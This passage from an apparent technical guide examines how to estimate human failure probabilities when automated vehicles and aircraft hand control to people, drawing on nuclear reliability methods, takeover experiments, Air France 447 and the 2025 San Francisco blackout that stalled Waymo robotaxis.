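THERP's equations link one human action to another. Analysts choose the level of dependence by how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. None of this covers a human failure that follows a machine failure, and THERP gives no guidance on which level would suit a driver whose automated car has just failed in fog.

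The formula can still express a result worked out by other means. In the earlier example with ordinary and hard situations, the person's conditional failure probability of 36% corresponds to a degree of dependence of about 35%, between moderate and high. The scale cannot represent the opposite case, in which the machine fails mostly where people do well, because its lowest value is zero.

SPAR-H, a simpler method that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, kept the THERP equations but gave analysts a more mechanical way to choose the level of dependence between two actions. The analyst answers questions about whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close together in time and place, and whether new cues appear between them. This makes two analysts more likely to choose the same level, but it does not make the weights assigned to the levels more accurate.

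### Where the weights come from

In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann described their models and error probabilities as their own hypotheses. They had to base them partly on experience, interviews and incident reports because there was little objective data from nuclear plants. Yang and Park found no documented basis for the 5%, 14.3% and 50% weights. Swain and Guttmann recommended updating these weights when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

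Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from an experiment in which student operators raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. They used students because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For a pair of steps in the procedure, they took the trials in which the first step failed and worked out the share c in which the second failed as well. Rearranging the formula then gives the degree of dependence:

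a = (c − k) / (1 − k)

The results for the eight pairs in Yang and Park's table ranged from 20% to 100%. All eight are above THERP's moderate level, and four are above its high level. Yang and Park reasonably concluded that a single level cannot describe the dependence between human actions, but the individual values are very uncertain.

Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, with one or two joint failures. For one of the two estimates of 100%, the first step failed in only one trial, and the second step failed in that trial too. A standard 95% confidence interval for one failure out of one runs from 2.5% to 100%, so that result is compatible with almost any degree of dependence.

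All eight pairs also had at least one joint failure. A pair with none would get an estimate of zero, even if its steps might prove strongly linked in a larger sample. A table of only pairs with joint failures therefore makes dependence look stronger than it would across all pairs.

Yang and Park also had to assume the base probability. They reasoned that earlier steps could have influenced every action in the experiment, so the data contained no failure rate free of dependence. They used 0.001, the standard SPAR-H value for an action. The students were much less reliable than that, failing the first steps in the table in 6% to 33% of trials.

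This assumption can change the result considerably. Step 8.4 of the procedure failed in about a third of the trials overall, and in 53% of those where step 4.1 had failed. The degree of dependence between the two steps is 53% if the base probability is 0.001, but 30% if it is one third. One third may be too high, for the reason Yang and Park gave, but 0.001 is surely too low for these students. Some students were probably also worse than others at every step, which would produce joint failures even if no step affected the next.

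Yang and Park used the experiment to compare pairs of steps on six factors that might affect dependence. Together, the factors explained 37% of the variation. Dependence was weaker when the two steps used different parts of the control display. It was stronger when the steps required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because a diagnosis and the action that follows it are really one task. Yang and Park called the analysis preliminary. For now, an assessor can use it to justify calculating the result at several levels of dependence, but not to choose better weights.

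### What IDHEAS-DEP changes

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer method, the analyst considers why the first failure would make the second more likely. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) lists five relationships to check. Two human actions may involve the same functions or systems, be close in time, or share personnel, a location or a procedure. If none of these applies, the analyst treats the actions as independent.

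Complete dependence requires that both actions use the same procedure, that a problem with that procedure is likely to have caused the first failure, and that nobody has an opportunity to recover before the second action. In all other cases, the analyst goes through a list of ways the first failure could make the second action harder. For instance, the crew might misunderstand the state of the plant, have less time left, or be unable to reach the equipment.

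For a quick estimate, the analyst removes the effects that do not apply and rates each of the others low, medium or high, with a probability attached to each rating. If P₂ is the second action's own failure probability and d₁, d₂ and so on are the probabilities for the effects, then:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = 1 − (1 − P₂)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

With invented values of 0.01 for the action itself and 0.05 and 0.1 for two effects, the result is 0.15. This happens to match THERP's moderate level, but with this method the analyst can see which effect contributes most and try to remove it. When the analyst does not know enough to rate an effect, the rating defaults to high.

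Kichline and colleagues treat the effect of closeness in time as negligible if the crew has at least four times as long as the second action takes. A two-minute action would therefore need at least eight minutes. They also treat the dependence between two failures as broken if a relevant action succeeds between them. A success in the plant may not count if it does nothing to correct a misunderstanding in the control room.

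Like THERP, the method covers only pairs of human failures. An assessor could adapt its questions by replacing the first human error with the automation's failure. Asking about shared resources would have pointed to the backlog at Waymo's remote assistance centre during the San Francisco blackout, when many cars needed the same staff at once.

Kichline and colleagues told analysts not to count conditions that would have existed even without the first failure. In such an adaptation, this excludes fog and a driver's loss of practice after months of automated driving. The instruction prevents double counting only if P₂ already includes the effects of both conditions. If P₂ comes from alert, practised drivers on a clear day, the calculation leaves out these two sources of dependence.

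### Rules that use time or a class instead of a probability

Nuclear safety rules often give no credit for operator action in the first minutes of an accident. During this grace period, automatic systems must keep the plant safe without any human action. A common value is thirty minutes for actions in the control room, which German rules have long used.

A grace period addresses Bainbridge's concern about people who must act before they know what the process is doing. It helps less with faults that remain confusing. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators took more than two hours to isolate a valve that had stuck open. A grace period also does not stop people from making things worse in the meantime. The same crew cut back the emergency cooling water within about five minutes.

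Drivers have much less time to respond. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must start a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally by slowing to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request starts, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. For an event the system can plan for, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop in time even if the driver never reacts.

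A safety argument can therefore allow for a driver who is asleep or distracted, as long as it also accounts for the danger of a stationary car on a motorway. The ten seconds are the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to respond, not evidence that drivers are ready by then. The rule offers less protection against a driver who takes the wheel after three seconds and steers into a car they had not seen. It offers none against a silent failure, because the system issues a request only if it detects a problem.

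ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, comes closer to a probability. Engineers assign each hazardous event a controllability class, according to how many drivers or other road users could avoid the harm. The second edition, from 2018, has these classes:

| Class | Share who can usually avoid harm | Implied failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Not stated |
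| C1 | 99% or more | 0.01 or less |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| C3 | Less than 90% | More than 0.1 |

The boundaries are the same 0.1 and 0.01 that HSE uses for operators. A favourable class also lowers the integrity level required of the equipment. For the most severe and most frequent hazards, the required level drops from D, the strictest, to C when the class moves from C3 to C2, and to B when it moves to C1.

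Engineers judge controllability for a specific fault in a specific driving situation. This is better than using a single figure for every alarm, because it can account for situations that are hard for both the car and the driver. But the standard assumes a driver who is fit to drive, properly trained and obeying the law, so the controllability class can overstate how well someone would cope if they had stopped paying attention because the automation usually works. Hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot see through fog, fall under a separate standard, ISO 21448.

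To test a controllability class, ISO 26262 suggests 20 valid test runs per scenario as a basic indication. If all 20 drivers cope, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that at least about 86% of drivers would, which is not enough for C2. Showing 90% with the same confidence would take 29 drivers without a failure, and showing 99% would take 299.

Aircraft certifiers have traditionally assumed that a pilot starts to correct an autopilot fault in cruise about three seconds after recognising it. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted nose-down commands without simulating the other warnings that the same faulty sensor would set off.

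## Finding out when the automation hands over

Before choosing a failure probability for the person, an assessor has to find out which situations the automation hands over, and how often.

### Listing the triggers

A trigger is a condition that makes the automation fail or hand over control. Engineers can find many triggers in the design, because they program the system to hand over when the motorway ends or a camera stops working. They can find others that nobody planned for in test records and accident reports.

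For each trigger, the assessor should record the cause, the time budget, what the person can see when the handover starts, and whether the cause also impairs the person or anyone who could help. The table shows these entries for an imaginary Level 3 car on a motorway, with invented time budgets.

| Trigger | Cause | Time budget | What the driver can see | What else the cause impairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
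| The motorway ends | The system may not drive beyond this point | Minutes | A clear road and signs | Nothing |
| A camera stops working on a clear day | Broken cable | 10 seconds or more, if other sensors still work | Everything, plus a warning | Nothing |
| The cameras lose the lane in fog | Fog scatters the light | A few seconds | A few car lengths of road | The driver's sight and that of drivers behind; rescue crews also arrive more slowly |
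| The cameras lose the lane in low sun | Glare | A few seconds | Little straight ahead | The sight of everyone driving in that direction |
| Lane markings conflict at roadworks | Workers left the old lines visible | A few seconds | Both sets of lines, cones and the car in front | The driver's judgement, to some extent |
| A tyre bursts, with no takeover request | Damage to the tyre | About a second | A clear road, while the car pulls to one side | The driver's control of the car |

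Each row should describe a cause, because one warning message can have several. A broken cable and thick fog could both trigger the same "camera unavailable" message. Drivers would probably cope well with the broken cable and badly with the fog, so a single row for both would hide the difference.

The last column takes the most work because the analyst has to look beyond the vehicle. Fog that makes one automated car hand over will probably make others nearby do the same within minutes. This matters a great deal if the cars share a few remote staff, but hardly at all if each car has its own driver.

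The assessor also needs to know how often each trigger occurs, which companies rarely publish. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a 2026 inquiry in which all seven automated-vehicle developers questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Tesla did tell California's regulator that its remote operators help at unexpected road closures, at emergency scenes and in confused traffic, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. An outsider could add those triggers to a table but could not weight them without knowing how often each occurs.

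### Whether machines give up where people do badly

The worked example with ordinary and hard situations assumed that 90% of the machine's failures occur in the hard ones. This assumption raised the person's conditional failure probability to 36%, so it needs checking against real records.

California has collected disengagement records from companies that test automated cars with a driver on board. In these records, a disengagement is when the automated mode was switched off because the technology failed or because safe driving required it. Google's *Self-Driving Car Testing Report on Disengagements of Autonomous Mode* (2015) covers 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles.

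| Cause recorded by Google | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| Perception error | 119 |
| Software fault | 80 |
| Unwanted manoeuvre by the car | 55 |
| Hardware fault | 39 |
| Another road user behaving recklessly | 23 |
| Weather | 13 |
| Wrong prediction of what another road user would do | 8 |
| Roadworks | 3 |
| Emergency vehicle | 1 |

Weather, roadworks, emergency vehicles and reckless road users, which caused 40 disengagements (12%), are the causes most likely to be hard for a human driver too. If the driver fails in 40% of these cases and 1% of the rest, as in the worked example, the conditional failure probability is about 6%. But perception errors could also include cases that are hard for people. One error might involve a harmless branch that the software took for an obstacle, and another a pedestrian whom nobody could see against the sun. If every perception error were hard for people,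 hard cases would make up 47% of disengagements and the conditional failure probability would be 19%.

The premise that automation hands over where people do badly therefore holds less strongly in these records than in the worked example. But the lower result is still about four times the person's 1.4% average over all demands in that example.

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee et al., 2018) examined 5,328 disengagements from several companies and attributed 64% to the machine-learning systems for perception and control. This helps an engineer decide what to repair, but it doesn't show whether a person would also have struggled. Perception could have failed because of fog, which hinders people too, or because of an oddly shaped shadow, which probably doesn't. An assessor would need someone to watch the recordings and judge how hard each scene was for a person.

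Both data sets are also old, and they reflect where companies chose to test. A company that seldom tests in fog will record few disengagements in fog. The mix of causes could be very different on a foggy motorway, even with the same car.

In some recent failures, the automation got wrong a situation that a person could handle. On California freeways, police sometimes slow traffic by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes with its lights on. A Waymo robotaxi tried to drive past one of these rolling road blocks. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalled that his first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

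In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents in which, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, its robotaxis drove through construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A recall followed over closed freeway lanes and intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Most human drivers can recognise a closed lane, though they also have trouble at roadworks.

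A person with a view of the road would probably have handled many of these scenes well, but only if asked. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff answer requests from the car and do not monitor vehicles continuously. If the software wrongly treats a closed lane as open and sends no request, the human fallback is never used. A list of triggers built only from recorded handovers would miss these failures, so the assessor should add them from incident reports and recalls.

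A system that asks a person for help can still get a wrong answer. Senator Markey's office cited a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote worker had given the car incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case neither the worker nor the software stopped the car. The senator's office suggested a slow connection or unfamiliarity with US road rules as possible causes, but had no evidence for either. For remote staff, the column on what the person can see should describe the pictures they receive and how old those pictures are.

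### The case for human adaptability

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, the safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to treating people mainly as a source of error. Designers work from an imagined version of the job, and the real job always differs from it. In their view, most systems work because people adapt to what the designers did not foresee, which makes human variability "an indispensable asset".

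In one example from heart surgery, anaesthetic teams had received a new monitoring system whose standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, they went through an elaborate routine of plugging in, labelling and calibrating sensors to get a screen they could use. They did this so regularly that they began to call this screen the "normal" one.

Hollnagel and Dekker also criticise learning from what went wrong while neglecting what went well. Their criticism applies to compiling triggers from accident reports, which record the handovers that ended badly but not, for example, the driver who steered safely round a confusing set of cones. An assessor who estimated the person's failure rate from accidents alone would greatly overestimate it.

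However, the paper presents an argument and no failure rates. It gives a reason to expect negative covariance in some rows of a trigger table, but it doesn't justify entering 0.01 instead of 0.1. People also need information to adapt. Hollnagel and Dekker point to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had little chance of countering software that the manufacturer had never told them about.

### Air France 447: the same lost measurement

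On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The crash is a clear case of an automated system and its human fallback losing the same information. The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012.

An airliner measures its airspeed with probes that face the oncoming air and sense its pressure. The A330 had three, each feeding a separate speed measurement. At cruising altitude, ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the measured speeds became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, followed shortly by the automatic thrust control.

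The pilots now had to fly by hand with the same faulty measurements that had stopped the autopilot. The BEA calculated that the airspeed was wrong on the captain's display for 29 seconds, on the standby instrument for 54 seconds and on the other pilot's display for at most 61 seconds. The ice affected all three probes, and both pilots depended on them for airspeed, so three probes and two pilots provided less redundancy than a diagram would suggest.

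The stall warning also depended on measured speed. It used separate sensors that detect the angle at which air meets the wing, but the computers rejected their readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots. Later in the descent, the aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below this limit, and the warning stopped although the stall continued. The warning could then return when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

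The pilots could still see the aircraft's attitude and engine settings, and a procedure existed for flying on those alone. The BEA examined more than a dozen earlier losses of airspeed on similar aircraft, and the crews kept control in those cases. So the dependence between autopilot and crew was strong but not complete. The measured speeds also became valid again well before the impact, so the blocked probes explain the start of the emergency better than the crew's failure to recover.

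In a trigger table, the entry for what the pilots can see would be "attitude and thrust, but not reliable airspeed". An assessor should look for a failure rate from pilots who had to fly under those conditions. A rate measured when the autopilot disconnected but every instrument still worked would be too low.

### One power cut and hundreds of handovers

A handover triggered by a dark traffic signal is easy to handle if it affects only one car. A remote worker looks at the car's pictures and confirms that it may cross. In the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, so many Waymo cars sent requests for this confirmation at once that the remote staff could not keep up.

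Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, claiming the number was a trade secret. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) released the number of stops in a filing to the regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer in situations that counted as needing outside help, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

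The SFCTA figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis therefore seems to be a count of stops, not cars. Waymo added that some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams or erratic drivers, so not all 1,593 were unanswered requests.

Waymo's account of the timing is more useful to an assessor than the totals. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble, so a test of the remote staff that ended at 4 p.m. would have found nothing wrong. At about 5 p.m., requests to the remote staff rose well above their usual volume and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

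San Francisco's transport agency described the consequences in a filing for the city's emergency services, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The filing lists 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Seven incidents involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The filing describes blocked streets and delayed responders, but no collisions. The city thought its records missed many incidents because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

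The power cut also added to the workload of the people who might have cleared the streets. Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a city supervisor, at a hearing in March, contrasted waits of this length with the 30-second limit in a new state law.

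Waymo's hotline had failed before the power cut, which the company called a novel challenge. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. That incident should have led Waymo to ask what else could overload its staff.

Accounts differ on whether the cars could reach the staff. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo instead blames the volume of requests. A backlog fits the timing better, because the cars coped for hours after the first traffic signals went dark, though some could have had connection problems too. Soon after the event, Smith suggested another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which is that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can create longer delays than a staff shortage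 alone.

Waymo's published figure is about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The figure dates from 17 February 2026, two weeks before the hearing at which the company declined to give the ratio. It does not show how many agents were working on the night of the power cut. Cyprus Mail put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars that December.

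About half of the agents work in the Philippines, which worried several politicians. The distance was probably an advantage here, because a blackout in San Francisco could not cut off the power to an office in another country. But wherever they worked, the agents were one limited group serving the whole fleet.

A driver in every car avoids this limit. Tesla (2026), a competitor, told the regulator that its cars with driver assistance completed all their rides that day without interruption. Tesla had an interest in saying so and didn't give the number of rides, but it makes sense that cars with their own drivers would not have to queue for an answer at a dark traffic signal.

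Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. Regulators have moved more slowly on the wider problem. State rules approved in April 2026 let police cite the companies that own driverless cars for traffic violations (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) issued a proposed decision in September in the proceeding that collected the filings on the power cut. The decision has no legal effect unless the commissioners approve it.

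### How quickly a queue forms

Invented numbers can illustrate how a shared cause affects shared staff. Suppose 70 agents serve 2,500 cars, and each agent can answer one request a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a request about once an hour, so about 42 requests arrive every minute. The agents are busy 60% of the time, and a car almost never has to wait for a free agent.

A power cut then affects 800 of the cars, which start to ask every five minutes. The other 1,700 still ask once an hour. The number of requests per minute is:

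800 / 5 + 1,700 / 60 = 160 + 28 = 188

The agents can answer only 70 of these, so the backlog at first grows by about 118 requests a minute. Within five minutes several hundred cars are waiting.

The growth slows down because a waiting car does not send a new request. Let w be the time in minutes from a request to its answer, and suppose a car drives for five minutes, or an hour outside the affected area, before it asks again. An affected car then sends a request every 5 + w minutes, and any other car every 60 + w minutes. The backlog levels off when requests arrive as fast as the agents can answer them:

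800 / (5 + w) + 1,700 / (60 + w) = 70

This gives a w of about 12 minutes. The table compares this with w on an ordinary day and with w under a rule that agents always answer cars outside the affected area first.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut, one queue | Power cut, other cars first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to an answer, affected cars | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Time to an answer, other cars | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
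| Affected cars waiting at any moment | 13 of 800 | about 570 of 800 | about 590 of 800 |
| Other cars waiting at any moment | 28 of 1,700 | about 290 of 1,700 | 28 of 1,700 |

When all requests share one queue, the power cut also delays cars in cities that still have power. Giving those cars priority protects them and delays cars in the blacked-out city by only two more minutes, so the way a company sorts requests matters, as Smith suspected. Sorting them differently does little for the blacked-out city, where about 70% of the cars are stationary under either rule.

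If the crowded, unlit intersections are harder to judge and an answer takes 90 seconds instead of 60, the time from request to answer roughly doubles, to 25 minutes. Keeping every answer to about a minute would take more than 160 agents. The original 70 could just about keep up if each affected car requested help every 18 minutes instead of every five, so marking a region as blacked out could help more than hiring more agents.

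Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real numbers, because the companies do not publish how often cars request help or how long responses take. An average response time would not be enough. In the example, if the response time stays at 12 minutes for one hour in a month, the monthly average rises only from 60 seconds to just under 62.

An assessor should instead ask how many cars a single event could affect at most, how often each would request help, and how many requests the staff can answer per minute. In the example, if a car needs an answer within two minutes, the staff answer nearly every request in time on an ordinary day but almost none in time during the power cut. The probability that the human fallback fails then depends mostly on how often such events happen, and very little on how good the individual agents are.

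## Testing whether people take over well when asked

Once an assessor knows which situations the automation hands over, the next step is to find out how often people fail in each. Researchers have run many experiments on drivers who receive a takeover request, mostly in simulators, where a failed takeover hurts nobody. Silent failures need different experiments because the driver gets no request.

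### How a takeover experiment works

Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested 118 drivers in one critical takeover each. The drivers first practised switching the automation on and off. Then the simulated car followed another at 110 km/h while they read a text on a side screen for about six minutes. The car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, and an alert prompted the driver to take over. Two faster cars were coming up in the other lane, so the driver had to pull out between them, slow down and pull out behind them, or brake to a stop.

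In most experiments, researchers choose the time budget, the second task, the traffic and the hazard, and often repeat the takeover with different combinations of these. A common second task is the n-back, in which the driver says whether each item in a series matches the one n places earlier. Drivers who glance up from the task before the takeover request can start assessing the road early. The *PADA-AD Test* paper describes a simulator method that prevents this by keeping the screen black until the request. This is harder than taking over in a real car, where drivers can look out of the window at any time.

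Takeover time usually runs from the request until the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal through more than 10% of its travel. Researchers also record how steadily the driver steers, how hard they brake, and the minimum time to collision, which is the fewest seconds the car was from hitting something, given the speeds at that moment. Some also count collisions. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found 38 measures of takeover quality, but no agreed standard.

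A failure probability requires a measure that separates success from failure, so collisions are the most useful of these measures. They are still a narrow definition of failure, because they exclude cases where a driver swerves in front of another car and forces it to brake hard without hitting anything.

### Why a fast reaction is not a good takeover

In Schnebelen and colleagues' scenario, the first of the fast cars entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the takeover request. A driver who grabbed the wheel after one second and swerved left would probably have crashed, despite an excellent takeover time. The scenario came from an earlier experiment in which 59% of drivers collided with another vehicle.

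Drivers put their hands back on the wheel almost by reflex, but they take longer to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. Schnebelen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a harder second task did not delay drivers in returning their hands to the wheel but made their driving afterwards clearly worse. In another experiment, practical training helped drivers regain control faster but did not improve where they looked.

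*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests a gap between reacting and coping. In a simulator, 41 drivers each took over 32 times at 100 km/h when roadworks blocked the lane, with a time budget of 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds. The paper gives no overall collision rate, but it reports that a sample of 200 collisions was about 57.3% of the total, which implies roughly 349 collisions in 1,312 takeovers, or 27%. Takeover times of two to four seconds are common in this kind of experiment, so in most of these collisions the driver had probably reacted in time but then failed to change lanes safely.

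A 27% failure rate is far above the 10% that process plants allow for an operator responding to an alarm. But it comes from a scenario designed to be difficult, so it is a poor guide to handovers in general until someone works out how common such scenarios are.

### How much time people need

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues was the main source on takeover times for years. Liang and colleagues report that it covered 520 cases, with averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The mean is a poor basis for a time budget because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) points out that whether a car crashes usually depends on how long that particular driver takes.

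Liang and colleagues also compared eleven experiments that tested particular time budgets. The table shows four of them, one each from the teams of Gold, Dogan, Shahini and Wu.

| Experiment | Time budgets tested (seconds) | Mean takeover times (seconds) | Budget recommended (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 2013 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | At least 7 |
| Dogan, 2021 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 8 |
| Shahini, 2023 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | At least 8 |
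| Wu, 2024 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |

Drivers given more time to take over generally start later, but the delay uses only a little of the extra time. In Dogan's experiment, doubling the time budget from four to eight seconds delayed the average driver's first action by half a second, and the time left after that action rose from 1.7 to 5.2 seconds. A slower reaction can therefore go with a safer takeover, so an assessor who sees only reaction times could wrongly rate the shorter budget as safer.

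Liang and colleagues use "takeover buffer" to mean the time left in the recommended budget after a person has taken over. Across the ten experiments with usable data, people took over in 2.65 seconds on average, leaving an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

These figures depend heavily on what the researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven experiments, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer than any tested. An experiment that compares four seconds with seven can show that seven is better without showing that it is enough. Wu's 15 seconds alone raises the average buffer from about 5.3 to 6.0 seconds.

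Very long budgets have drawbacks too. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U: takeovers improve as the budget grows, then slowly get worse, partly because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. They based the curve on their reading of the literature and did not fit it to data. They also count comfort and efficiency as part of a good takeover, so the decline does not necessarily mean more crashes. The studies they cite mostly suggest that the safety benefit levels off.

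The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157 fall within the recommended range. But most of the recommendations are based on drivers whose average takeover time was below four seconds, whereas the probability of failure depends on the slowest drivers.

### Dense traffic, fog and mental load

Automation is likely to request a takeover when the road is busy or hard to see, so response times in these conditions matter more than an average over all experiments. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, summarised by Liang and colleagues, young drivers without a second task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level, and older drivers were about as fast as younger ones. Traffic also leaves drivers fewer options, because they have to find a gap before changing lanes.

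The evidence that light fog doesn't slow takeovers is weaker than it looks. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, had 30 drivers take over 18 times each, half the time in light fog with 140 metres of visibility. The fog had no significant effect on how fast they took over. However, the only hazard was the car they were following, which they could see in every trial because it was two to four seconds ahead at 80 km/h, or about 44 to 89 metres.

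An assessor therefore cannot use this result for fog that hides the hazard or leaves only a few car lengths of road in view. Peng and colleagues noted that earlier studies of fog had conflicting results. Their own clearest finding was that drivers started controlling the car sooner in urgent situations, taking an average of 2.73 seconds after pressing the takeover button if the vehicle ahead braked hard, compared with 5.29 seconds if it kept its speed.

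*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent experiment on mental load. It tested 38 drivers, with an average age of 28, in a simulator. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed car blocking the left lane. Before the request to take over, the driver had no second task, held a conversation or did a 2-back memory task. Each driver took over six times, once for each combination.

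The time drivers took to deal with the hazard depended much more on the type of hazard than on the second task. Drivers without a second task took about 15.1 seconds from their first action until the car was clear of the pedestrian, compared with 8.6 seconds for the crashed car. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, and their speed varied more. The conversation changed the time by an estimated 0.4 seconds and the memory task by less than 0.1 seconds. Neither effect was statistically significant, but either task could still have shortened or lengthened the time by about two seconds.

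Drivers with no second task rated the drive as more mentally demanding than drivers doing the memory task did, contrary to what the researchers expected. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching the automation with nothing else to do is itself tiring. This fits Bainbridge's point that people sustain attention poorly when little happens, and it means that banning second tasks may not produce a driver who is ready to take over.

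Several features of the experiment limit what an assessor can conclude from it. Stopping for a pedestrian takes longer than steering round a crashed car, so a longer manoeuvre is not necessarily a worse one. The pedestrian also came earlier in the session than the crashed car, so practice may explain some of the difference. The researchers excluded trials in which the driver never took control, which an assessor would have to examine as possible failures. The results support testing each kind of hazard separately, but they include no failure rate to use in a calculation.

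### Simulators and real roads

Real drivers might respond faster or more slowly than people in a simulator, and there is evidence for both. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang's meta-analysis. But these drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, whereas a Level 3 driver may be watching a film. Liang and colleagues also cite Eriksson and Stanton, who judged that seven seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers.

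Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, studied ordinary drivers on public roads. They used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly plays the part of the automation. The 30 participants each received four takeover requests. Before a request, they looked at the road less than in manual driving, and when it came, they first looked away from the road towards the instrument display. If there had been a hazard ahead, the request would have drawn their eyes away from it just as they needed to take over.

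Researchers can't responsibly stage a near-crash on a public road, so real-road experiments mostly test easy handovers. Simulators can present hard ones, but the driver knows that nobody will get hurt. An assessor could compare how drivers behave on the road and in the simulator during easy handovers. If they behave similarly, the simulator results for hard handovers become somewhat more believable, though still unconfirmed.

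### From test results to a conditional failure probability

The collision rate of 27% in Sun's experiment would be the conditional failure probability only for a car that hands over nowhere except at sudden roadworks. If such handovers made up 5% of a car's total and its driver never failed in the others, the figure would be 1.3%. To combine several scenarios, let f(i) be the share of people who fail in scenario i and w(i) the share of real handovers that are of this kind. Then:

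P(person fails, given a handover) = Σ w(i) × f(i)

As in the X-ray example, the shares must come from real use, not from the trial. Suppose 400 drivers each take over once (the numbers here are invented).

| Scenario | Drivers tested | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the motorway in light traffic | 200 | 2 | 1% | 40% |
| Camera fault on a clear day | 100 | 3 | 3% | 10% |
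| Roadworks in dense traffic | 60 | 12 | 20% | 30% |
| Fog | 40 | 16 | 40% | 20% |

In the whole experiment, 33 of the 400 drivers failed, or 8.3%. A company could present this as evidence for a failure probability below 0.1. Weighting by the real handovers gives a different answer:

0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.147

Drivers fail in almost 15% of handovers, and fog accounts for more than half of those failures. The experiment understated the failure rate because three quarters of its drivers faced the two easy scenarios, which make up only half of real handovers.

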